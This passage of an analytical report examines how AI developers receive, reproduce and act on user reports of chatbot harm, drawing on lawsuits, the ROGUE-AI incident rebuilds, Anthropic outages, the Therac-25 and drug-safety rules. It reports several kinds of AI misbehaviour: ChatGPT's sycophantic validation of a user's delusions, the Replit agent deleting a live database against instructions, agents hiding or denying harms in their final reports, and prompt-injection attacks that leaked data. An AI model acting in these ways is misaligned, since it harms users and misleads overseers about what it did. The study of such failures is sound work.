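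OpenAI could also have found the problem without Brooks. Adler ran safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed (programs that label text by type) on a conversation containing more than 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged 83.2% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and they would be easier to interpret alongside rates for ordinary chats, since a chatbot may agree with most people most of the time. Still, Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the behavior but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process.

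An OpenAI spokesperson said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. These changes are relevant to whether the behavior can recur, but they don't explain why Brooks received a reply about personalization settings after offering complete transcripts, a problem that more proof from him would not have solved.

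### Jane Doe

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe reported someone else's account. She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on April 9, sets out her allegations, which have not yet been tested at trial.

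She alleges that OpenAI had a warning about the man before she reported him. In August 2025 its automated system flagged his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored it, although one of its conversations was titled "Violence list expansion". If that is accurate, a human reviewer with access to the log made a worse decision than the software did. Reviewers need the power to reverse automatic bans, because filters also flag novelists and historians, but a reversal this important seems to need a second reviewer.

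On November 13, 2025, Doe sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She identified the user as her stalker, described the reports, and warned that ChatGPT was reinforcing his delusions. OpenAI allegedly called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, then did not restrict the account or write to her again. She alleges that the man went on to make death threats with ChatGPT's encouragement. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and by April he was about to leave a mental health facility because of a procedural error by the state.

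OpenAI, however, said it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe sued the next day. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the reply she says she received in November, unless "the situation" meant something narrower, such as the man's expected release. OpenAI's correspondence records could show whether it knew earlier.

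At an emergency hearing on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. A temporary order like this protects someone while a court prepares to hear the case, and it doesn't decide whether OpenAI mishandled Doe's notice.

The order on the logs matters for the burden of proof because Doe could not see the conversations. Her complaint relies on the documents the man sent her, his descriptions of his chats, emails to OpenAI that he copied her on, and changes in his behavior. These are good evidence that somebody was harassing her and fair evidence that ChatGPT wrote the reports, but much weaker evidence of what the man asked for and whether ChatGPT resisted.

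OpenAI had reasons to require some proof before suspending an account over a notice like hers. An angry former partner could invent one to get somebody banned, and the account holder has privacy interests. But these reasons don't justify leaving the log unread, since a reviewer could have tested her claims against it without revealing its contents to her. OpenAI could also have told her whether it had completed a review. Instead, if her account is right, she waited five months and had to go to court.

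### Sorting thin, mistaken and machine-written reports

Regulators get reports that are harder to check than either of these. The journalist Ellen Glover wrote in January 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, had reportedly received more than 200 complaints about ChatGPT. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that seven complaints to the agency alleged that a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. In one, from March 2025, a woman reported that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents.

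Her complaint is much like the invented medicine case, except that a mother is writing in place of the patient. She names the product, the advice and the injury, which is enough to justify a closer look. But like the daughter who reported "some chatbot", she may not be able to supply the wording of the chat, and the Commission can't look it up. Brooks could offer every word of his conversations, and Doe had documents that ChatGPT had apparently written, while the mother has only what her son told her or what she saw. A report with so little support can still be entirely true, and a developer could confirm or refute much of it in minutes if it had the son's permission and his account name.

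The number of potential reports makes this difficult for developers. Tech Justice Law Project cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs consistent with a mental health crisis such as mania or psychosis. If one in 100 of them, or a relative, wrote to the company, it would receive 5,600 reports a week. At the $200 a review assumed earlier, reading all the logs would cost about $58 million a year. A company with 800 million weekly users could afford that, though it is a large budget for a support department.

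A well-written report used to suggest that its author had taken care over it, but AI has made writing quality a poor guide to effort. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 120,918 bug reports sent to 101 open-source software projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports left out fewer details than others from the same project and period, but project maintainers were no more likely to confirm them.

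The study also examined how maintainers handled reproducers, the code or steps meant to make a bug happen again. Only 34 reproducers were identifiably AI-generated, and maintainers rejected eight of them (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the rest. The odds of rejection were about eight times as high for the AI-generated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about three to 19 times. This is fairly strong evidence that maintainers rejected AI-generated reproducers more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

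In the same study, however, reports had 2.25 times the odds of being valid when reporters used AI to reproduce or test a bug. The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April that share had recovered to around 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the challenge as "high volume, high quality". Junk was no longer the main burden, but good reports also take time to handle.

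A bug in ordinary software usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps, but a chatbot's answer may not. However, a chatbot's developer can often look up what happened, while an open-source maintainer generally can't see what happened on a stranger's computer. Reproduction steps are therefore less necessary for a first look at a chatbot complaint, and demanding them from patients could do harm, because many would ask a chatbot to write the steps. Liu and colleagues advise maintainers to ask for the failure as the person first saw it, kept separate from any AI-written diagnosis. A support team could adopt that rule for chatbot complaints with few changes.

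### A single form, and whom it would serve

Better forms could make some of this sorting easier. Across the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US research organization that records attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Recipients wanted to know the model version, the product, and whether the flaw was already public, since that affects how quickly they must act. Most forms had no specific field for the version or product, and only two had one for whether the flaw was public.

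Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who send reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted long ones. The FLARE-AI form is meant to suit both groups. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

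The system then produces a file that other software can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to any selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, without filling out a separate form for each. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. It is designed to let recipients who connect their own systems send back status updates, which would have shown Doe whether anyone was still working on her notice.

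Some of the same people had made a broader appeal in March 2025. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarized a paper with 34 authors that called for standard flaw reports, bounties that cover more than security, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. The paper also called for a safe harbor, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow the rules. Without that promise, terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter these researchers.

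That appeal was openly for independent researchers. For flaws in a model's output, it recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A researcher can measure this by running a prompt 500 times, but the woman with the tablets can't reasonably rerun a conversation that took weeks and included her medical history. She also has little use for a safe harbor, since she broke no terms by asking about her medicine. She needs an easy way to attach the conversation and some assurance that a person will read it.

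FLARE-AI comes closer to providing this. Its compulsory fields cover who is reporting, which system was involved, what kind of flaw it was, what happened and when, and what the effects were. The daughter in the earlier example could answer all of them from home. An optional field takes a session identifier that helps the developer find the log, and some developers asked for links that would generate it automatically. If she could copy the identifier from her mother's phone, the developer could find the conversation without her having to quote any of it.

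Making a useful report anonymously is harder than the survey's count might suggest. A researcher can leave no name when describing a flaw that anyone can test, but a patient who wants the developer to check her own conversation has to identify it. This usually means identifying herself to the developer, though she could ask that nobody else learn her name. Withholding all contact details also leaves the reviewer with no one to ask what happened next. Maintainers left many AI-discovered bugs without a verdict, and Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that this may be because those reports had no person behind them to answer questions.

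It is unclear whether ordinary people would use the form. Academics who were consulted asked whether it was meant for everyday users or experts, and the designers chose to serve both by revealing questions gradually. But they tested the form with security researchers, who reported flaws they had already found, and the groups they consulted did not include ordinary chatbot users. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future research. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing channels, so a patient is unlikely to find a separate website on her own. A link to the form beside the thumbs-down button would reach far more people.

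FLARE-AI still sends its reports to developers' existing systems and official email addresses, where the developers' staff decide what to do with them. Brooks had already given OpenAI most of what the form requires and had offered the transcripts. A clearer form might have moved his message past the automated screener sooner, but someone would still have had to recognize it as a report of harm.

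## What it means to reproduce a reported behavior

Once a developer recognizes a message as a report of harm, it usually tries to reproduce the behavior, which means making it happen again under conditions as close as possible to the original. If the attempt fails, the reporter may hear that engineers "could not reproduce" the problem. The woman in the medicine case can't tell much from that phrase about how thorough the attempt was. Someone may have typed her last question into a fresh chat twice, or a team may have restored her memory settings and run the whole conversation 3,000 times.

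### Replays, reruns and matched controls

The closest test is a replay, in which engineers give the model the exact conversation up to the disputed answer, with the same model version, system prompt, stored memories and settings, and let it answer again. If the model repeats the advice to stop the tablets, it can clearly give that advice in that conversation, which supports her claims that it happened and that it can happen again. If the model doesn't repeat the advice, she may still be right, because its answers vary and the original could have been a rare one. The log is better evidence of what the chatbot told her that evening than any replay.

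Replays can work well when the full context is available. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) took 208 test sessions in which an AI agent had accidentally done harm, went back to the first harmful step in each, and let the same model choose again five times. Only 14 sessions were rare slips that the model mostly did not repeat. But each test contained a specific trap, such as a command that wiped a live database, so the result may not apply to an isolated sentence of medical advice.

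A broader test reruns the same kind of situation many times. Engineers could write several hundred conversations in which patients say that a prescribed medicine makes them tired, with different wordings and histories, and count how often the chatbot tells them to stop taking it. This gives a rate, which a single replay can't, and it covers other patients as well as the woman who complained.

Varying the wording matters because small changes can bring out behavior that the original wording does not. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that kept rewording ordinary computer tasks, keeping them harmless and realistic, until an agent did something unsafe. In one case, a request to set up a restricted account led the agent to turn on password logins for the whole system. Among tasks involving the operating system, up to 72.5% of the starting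 variations ended in harm with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. Ordinary users would meet such failures much less often, because the software searched for wordings that failed. The method is therefore useful for showing that a behavior can occur, but not for measuring how often it does.

A matched control is a rerun of the reported situation with only the suspected cause removed. Suppose engineers suspect that the woman's old message about distrusting her tablets led to the bad advice. They could run the conversation 100 times with that message in memory and 100 times without it. If the bad advice appeared in 30 runs with the message and one run without it, the chatbot's use of memory would be the likely cause. That would help show a defect because it identifies something the developer can fix, although people could still disagree about what the chatbot should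 have said.

| Test | The behavior occurred | It can recur | It is a defect | It caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the exact conversation | Some support if the answer returns, little evidence against it if not | Yes, in this conversation | Little | No |
| Many reruns of the same kind of situation | Little | Yes, with a rate | Some, by showing how widely it happens | No |
| Comparison with a matched control | Little | Yes, with and without the suspected cause | The most, by identifying a cause | No |

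The last column differs for agents whose actions are themselves the harm. If an agent deletes files, a rerun on copies can show that its command destroys them, whereas no rerun can show whether the woman stopped taking her tablets or why she fell ill.

### How many clean tries are enough

Suppose a model gives the reported answer with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that one try doesn't produce that answer is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n tries produces it is (1 − p)^n.

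A developer that wants to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence needs enough clean tries to reduce this chance to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so the developer needs about 3/p clean tries.

| True rate of the behavior | Chance that 50 tries all miss it | Clean tries needed to rule it out |
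|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | About 30 |
| 1% | 61% | About 300 |
| 0.8% | 67% | About 375 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | About 30,000 |

The 95% describes the test, not the model. If the true rate were p or higher, a clean run this long would happen at most one time in 20. The rule applies only to clean runs, since a single reappearance of the answer proves that it can recur.

The 0.8% row uses the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that the August 2025 routing error initially sent to the wrong servers. Fifty independent tests would have missed those servers about 67% of the time, so an engineer who ran 50 careful tests and found nothing would have had little reason to doubt the users who complained. The chance of missing the problem was probably higher, because some misrouted requests presumably still got good answers. If one in four misrouted requests produced a visible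 problem, the rate would fall to 0.2%. Fifty tests would then miss it 90% of the time, and ruling it out would take 1,500 tests.

The time and place of the tests mattered even more. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, 50 independent tests would almost certainly have included at least one of them. Customers could also reach the model through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where Anthropic put the share at no more than 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A tester on Google's service would have needed at least about 750,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once.

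All these figures assume that each test is routed independently, but the routing was "sticky" and tended to return a user to the same server. If the routing were perfectly sticky and an engineer ran all 50 tests in one session, either every test would reach a wrong server or none would. The chance that none would is 99.2% instead of 67%, so the 50 tests would reveal no more about the routing than one. Real routing was less rigid, so the true figure was somewhere between the two.

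The remedy is to spread tests over fresh sessions, different accounts and times of day. It also helps to test in an affected user's own session, where the fault may persist. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, compared with 0.8% of requests initially, partly because each user sent many messages.

### Rebuilding public incidents

Outsiders usually can't replay a conversation, because they have neither the log nor the original version of the product. They can still test whether the cause named in a report can produce the reported harm. ROGUE-AI, a system Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, does this for incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action. The system is a team of AI agents that collect reports, check them against their sources and build the tests.

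ROGUE-AI treats each report as a claim that, in a given setting and task, a particular hazard causes an agent to do a certain harm more often than it would without the hazard. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In ROGUE-AI's rebuild of the incident, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search, and running the usual tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the same tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is the rate of harm in the rebuild minus the rate in the control.

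The system checked 253 reported incidents. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after correcting something, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a news story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's own investigation blamed on human error. Outright false reports were rare in this collection, but nearly a third contained a mistake. These were public incidents that somebody had thought worth writing up, and private complaints may well be less accurate.

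The agents built 108 replications of 96 incidents from the reports that qualified. Before the main tests, a scripted "reckless" agent had to cause the harm in the replication and fail to cause it in the control. A model from a different company reviewed each replication. Ordinary code then checked the files, payments and messages left at the end to determine whether harm had occurred, so an agent could not avoid a finding of harm by explaining its actions.

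Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each ran three times in every condition. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the control sessions. This is strong evidence that the hazards mattered, because the tasks alone produced almost no harm. In seven replications, however, the control differed from the rebuild in other ways besides the hazard, and those differences may explain part of the gap there.

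Wang and colleagues also report that the system reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. The five recent models caused harm at least once in 57 of the 108, or about 53%. Another 39 were reproduced in a second stage, when the system retried the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of these without any change to the test, and the other 16 were reproduced after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The 89% therefore measures how often at least one tested model could be made to repeat the mistake within the terms of the report. The 53% rate for recent models is more relevant to a customer who wants to know whether today's product is safe.

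The second stage also showed that a failed reproduction can easily mislead. Eleven of the 51 failures depended on a product detail the public report had left out. In four attacks on AI assistants, for instance, the app automatically displayed an image in the agent's reply, and loading that image sent private data to the attacker. A test without the image display would have found nothing, no matter how many times it was run. Once the builders restored the missing details, eight of the 11 reproduced.

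Twelve replications never reproduced the reported behavior. In seven of these, the report described the harmful command but little of the session that led to it, so the builders had to guess the context. Wang and colleagues accept that such a failure doesn't show that the report is false.

The Replit rebuild shows how much the result depends on who runs the test and what they use. Across the five models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna, one of the two OpenAI models, never wiped them in 60 further sessions. A developer that tested only that model could truthfully report that it could not reproduce the deletion. By the 3/p rule, it could also put the deletion rate below about 5%, but only for that model in that rebuild.

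A successful rebuild shows that a cause can produce a harm, but only records from the day can show that it did so in the original event. ROGUE-AI has no access to company logs, and few reports name the model version, so it tests recent models in a simulated setting. A suitable rebuild of the Swedish television story might well have shown an agent deleting a season of video, but the story would still have been wrong.

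The agent's own account is also unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A chatbot's admission of fault is not much better evidence than its denial, since both are generated text. A screenshot of an admission should therefore count for little compared with the log.

### Two investigations at Anthropic

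Anthropic twice struggled to reproduce what its users saw, even though it had the logs, the servers and the model versions. Both cases involved poor answers rather than injuries, so they apply to reports of harm only by analogy. But engineers would use the same tools to look for a dangerous answer.

Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025. The complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then there were three faults. The routing error had begun on August 5. On August 25, a wrong setting made some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. At about the same time, new code exposed an older fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, and that fault could make the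 software drop the most likely next word.

Then a change on August 29, meant to spread requests across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change because it seemed routine. Because of the sticky routing, the complaints also appeared to contradict each other.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its tests had missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. The results were also noisy enough to hide a small decline. Whether the compiler fault appeared depended on which operations ran around it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

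Some users suspected that Anthropic secretly served a worse model when demand was high. Anthropic denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is the company's own account, but it also shows why the suspicion was reasonable. The share of misrouted requests changed from hour to hour, so a user who noticed that Claude was worse on some evenings could have been seeing a real decline caused by misrouting rather than demand.

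The second episode was the run of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, which had three causes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. The bug came from a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning only once, when a user resumed an idle session. The changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline.

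At first, neither staff use of the tool nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company, so staff were using a slightly different product from customers. The other changed how the tool displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

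*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said that some changes were for users' benefit, and on April 23 published its detailed account. Outside measurements gave no clear answer in the meantime. One security firm told Forbes that Claude's code quality had dropped by 47%, while another found security flaws in 50% to 52% of the coding tasks it gave to three Claude models, with little difference between old and new. The two firms measured different things, and a benchmark run on the model alone could easily miss a fault in the program built around it.

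Many users believed that a shortage of computing power was the real cause. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said the faults had specific technical causes and denied degrading its models intentionally. By that account, the theory of secret rationing was wrong. Users still had some reason to suspect it, because the company had openly lowered the default effort to save time and had designed the faulty March 26 change to make resumed sessions cheaper.

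Users also misjudged which problems were related. They experienced the effects of three causes as one decline. Their complaints that usage limits were running out too fast seemed unrelated, but Anthropic believes the reasoning bug caused that problem too. A triage team that dismissed reports because their explanations were wrong would have discarded accurate observations in both years.

Anthropic said that users who sent feedback from inside the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. This is the best evidence here for asking more of people who report problems. However, these users were mostly programmers, who can rerun their work from the same files, while a patient has no comparable way to rerun three weeks of conversation about her health.

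### The Therac-25

An older case clearly shows the danger of relying on a failed reproduction. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two fatal overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas.

On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She resumed the treatment, as she usually did when the machine paused. In fact the patient had received an overdose. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later.

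Two AECL engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested an electrical fault instead, but an independent firm looked for one and found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who received an overdose and died on May 1.

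The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort, they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. If someone edited the prescription quickly enough, one part of the software registered the correction but another did not, leaving the machine set up for two different treatments at once. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

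More tests like the engineers' first ones would not have helped. If they typed slowly every time, the chance of triggering the fault was close to zero on each try, so 3,000 tries would have missed it just as 30 would. The 3/p rule covers only the conditions tested. The hospital's record was misleading for a related reason. It had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident, which by the rule would put the risk below about 0.6% per patient. But the operator had become faster with experience, so the risk had probably risen over those two years.

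AECL was also inconsistent about what a failed reproduction meant. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it assumed a faulty switch was to blame, although its engineers could not reproduce that failure either, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. It modified its machines and wrote that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed a striped burn, hospital staff decided the machine could not have caused it, partly because of that assurance. Leveson and Turner add that AECL told the hospital there had apparently been no similar injuries.

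The same software fault existed in an older machine, the Therac-20. A physicist in Chicago couldn't reproduce it at first, but two months later he noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. Reproducing a fault therefore doesn't establish how much harm it can do, because that depends on what other protections are in place.

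Unlike the Therac-25, a chatbot can respond differently even when every condition is the same. But its user may also have a habit that affects its responses and that she would never think to mention, such as returning to the same chat every evening. A developer that can't reproduce her report should ask her what she did before asking for more proof.

### Testing the right interface

A test can also fail to match the original because it accesses the model by a different route. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions that voters might ask. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was about one in three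 for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to a nonprofit's test because part of it had used Anthropic's developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

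Claude's website differs from its developer interface, or API, which lets other companies' software send requests directly to the model. On the website, Claude responds to questions about voter registration or polling places with a banner that leads to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Claude's elections data integration*. Anthropic has also listed changes to prompts on the website among its election safeguards, and these changes could alter the answer itself.

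The same argument had come up two years earlier. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models that have since been replaced. A majority of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the answers came through APIs, and said its public chatbot had directed users to official sources for most of the same questions. Google said its API might perform differently from its chatbot, and Anthropic said its election pop-up would not appear through the API. Proof News acknowledged the limitation but said many apps are built on APIs, so voters may be using them unknowingly.

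The objection is fair when a tester claims to show what visitors to a website see. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the answers, because somebody's app may deliver them to voters. A banner may persuade a voter to check the date, which makes harm less likely, but the wrong deadline is still on the screen.

Someone could settle most of this by putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and having the same people grade the answers without knowing which interface each came from. The company that raises the objection is usually best placed to run this comparison, since it knows which safeguards apply where. Meta did at least try its own chatbot. If a developer says only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, it has given a reason to run another test but has not shown that the result would change.

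Testing through the wrong interface can also hide a real problem. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so an outsider who tested the models there would have missed them and might have concluded that thousands of programmers were mistaken.

### What a "could not reproduce" reply should contain

A reporter can reasonably supply the conversation or a link to it, the date and rough time, and the app or website she used. The time matters because faults can come and go within hours. She should also say whether she had returned to an old chat, whether the behavior is still happening, and anything unusual about how she uses the product. Her theory of the cause can be optional, since users guessed wrongly in both of Anthropic's investigations and their observations were still useful. The developer should not reject a report over a missing detail that it can find in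 the log.

The developer's reply should begin with the log. If it contains the reported answer, the behavior occurred, and a failed replay is no reason to tell her otherwise. If engineers did run tests, the reply should state:

- which model version and interface they used, and whether these matched the original
- whether they restored the earlier conversation, memory, system prompt and settings
- how many times they tried, and over how many separate sessions, accounts and days
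- what they counted as the same behavior, and how often it appeared
- which original conditions they could not recreate

A useful reply to the woman might say that engineers restored her conversation and memory, reran the conversation 375 times in separate sessions on the original model version, and never saw the model advise her to stop the tablets. It would add that a rate above 0.8% is therefore unlikely under those conditions. She could then point out that the reply doesn't mention her connected email account, or ask why 0.8% is low enough.

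The right number of tries depends on how many people could face the same situation and how bad the result would be. Thirty might be plenty for a clumsy joke. But suppose 100,000 patients a month have similar conversations, and the developer would act if even ten of them received harmful advice. Ruling out that rate, 0.01%, takes about 30,000 tries in which the model never gives the advice.

Cost is the main objection. At an assumed two cents a try, 30,000 tries cost $600, three times the $200 assumed earlier for reading a log. Computing may not be the largest expense, because if an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, someone has to read about 300 of them. Long conversations cost more to replay, and testing an agent requires a safe copy of whatever it might delete. If a company ran 30,000 tries for each of 5,600 reports a week, the number in the earlier example about users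 in crisis, it would spend about $175 million a year, excluding the cost of reading flagged answers.

Cheap tests are possible, but they provide weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a ROGUE-AI replication at $3.28, including the runs on all five models. Rerunning the whole set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47, which is affordable before every release. But with three runs per model, a replication that found nothing could rule out only rates above roughly 11% to 20%, and dangerous medical advice would be unacceptable at far lower rates.

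The amount of testing becomes manageable if the standard applies to what the developer says instead of to every complaint it receives. A developer that has not run enough tests can write that it has read the log but has not tried to reproduce the answer. This requires no extra testing and is more honest than implying that it tried. One large set of reruns can also serve hundreds of reports about the same behavior. A company could avoid the standard by never claiming to have tested anything, but then it couldn't cite a failed reproduction as a reason to reject a report.

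Developers may also object that the original version no longer exists, or that describing the test would reveal a confidential system prompt. They can tell the user that engineers tested only the current version, so the result is not evidence about the version the user reported. They can also say whether the system prompt was the same without revealing its text.

A developer does not always need to reproduce a fault before acting on it. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 in 2025, but it undid the change on that model as a precaution. In Tyler, Hager took the Therac-25 out of service immediately after the second accident, before anyone had reproduced the failure.

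## How drug safety treats reports of suspected side effects

Drug regulators routinely act on reports of harm that nobody has reproduced, because it is rarely ethical to give a patient more of a medicine that seems to have hurt her. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, relies on reports from patients, doctors and companies because trials before approval usually involve too few people to reveal rare side effects. Its central rule is that people need only suspect a side effect to report it.

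The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires companies to treat any adverse event reported unprompted as a suspected adverse reaction, even if the reporter says nothing about the cause. An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to a patient who has taken a medicine, whatever the cause. It is an adverse reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. The guideline follows an international standard and took effect in the European Union in March 2026. The US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related".

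If a rule like this applied to chatbots, the woman in the medicine case would only have to say that a chatbot told her to stop her tablets and that she then fell ill. Others would have to find out whether the advice made her ill, whether it was a defect and whether it could recur.

### The minimum for a valid report

A report needs four elements before a company can send it to a regulator. The daughter's complaint about "some chatbot" has three of them, but it doesn't identify the product.

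| Element | What is enough for a medicine | The daughter's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable patient | One detail, such as age, sex or initials | Her mother |
| An identifiable reporter | A real person with first-hand knowledge of the event | Herself, since she saw the illness |
| A suspect product | At least one medicine | Missing |
| An event | At least one suspected reaction | The illness |

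To treat a patient and a reporter as "identifiable," the company only has to know that both are real people. This requirement helps it ask questions later and recognize duplicates. Reporters can remain anonymous if the company knows there is a person behind the report, but an online username alone doesn't establish that. A claim that "a few patients" fell ill is not a valid report until the company has details of at least one of them.

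If an element is missing, the company has to try to obtain it. The daughter could check her mother's phone for the app's name. When a journal article names only a drug's active substance and a company can't tell whether the product was its own, the European Medicines Agency says the company should presume that it was. A similar presumption about "some chatbot" would be unfair if it made a developer liable for the illness. The presumption is tolerable in drug safety because it leads only to a report, which notes that nobody identified the brand.

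The standard for reporting is higher when a company actively looks for cases, for example through a study, a patient support program or planned monitoring of social media. The company reports an event only if it or the reporter sees at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine was the cause. This makes sense because anyone who follows thousands of patients will record many illnesses that would have happened anyway, while a person who writes in unprompted has usually noticed some connection. By the same reasoning, a developer that scans millions of chats for signs of delusion should assess what the software finds before reporting it, but should report an email like Allan Brooks's without first deciding whether ChatGPT caused his distress.

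### Deadlines, and no admission of blame

The US rule requires companies to report an event within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects, and other events that may need treatment to prevent one of these. Companies must also investigate promptly, send any new information within another 15 days, and record failed attempts to learn more. They submit less urgent reports quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. They must keep their records, including correspondence, for ten years, and can lose approval to sell the drug if they don't comply.

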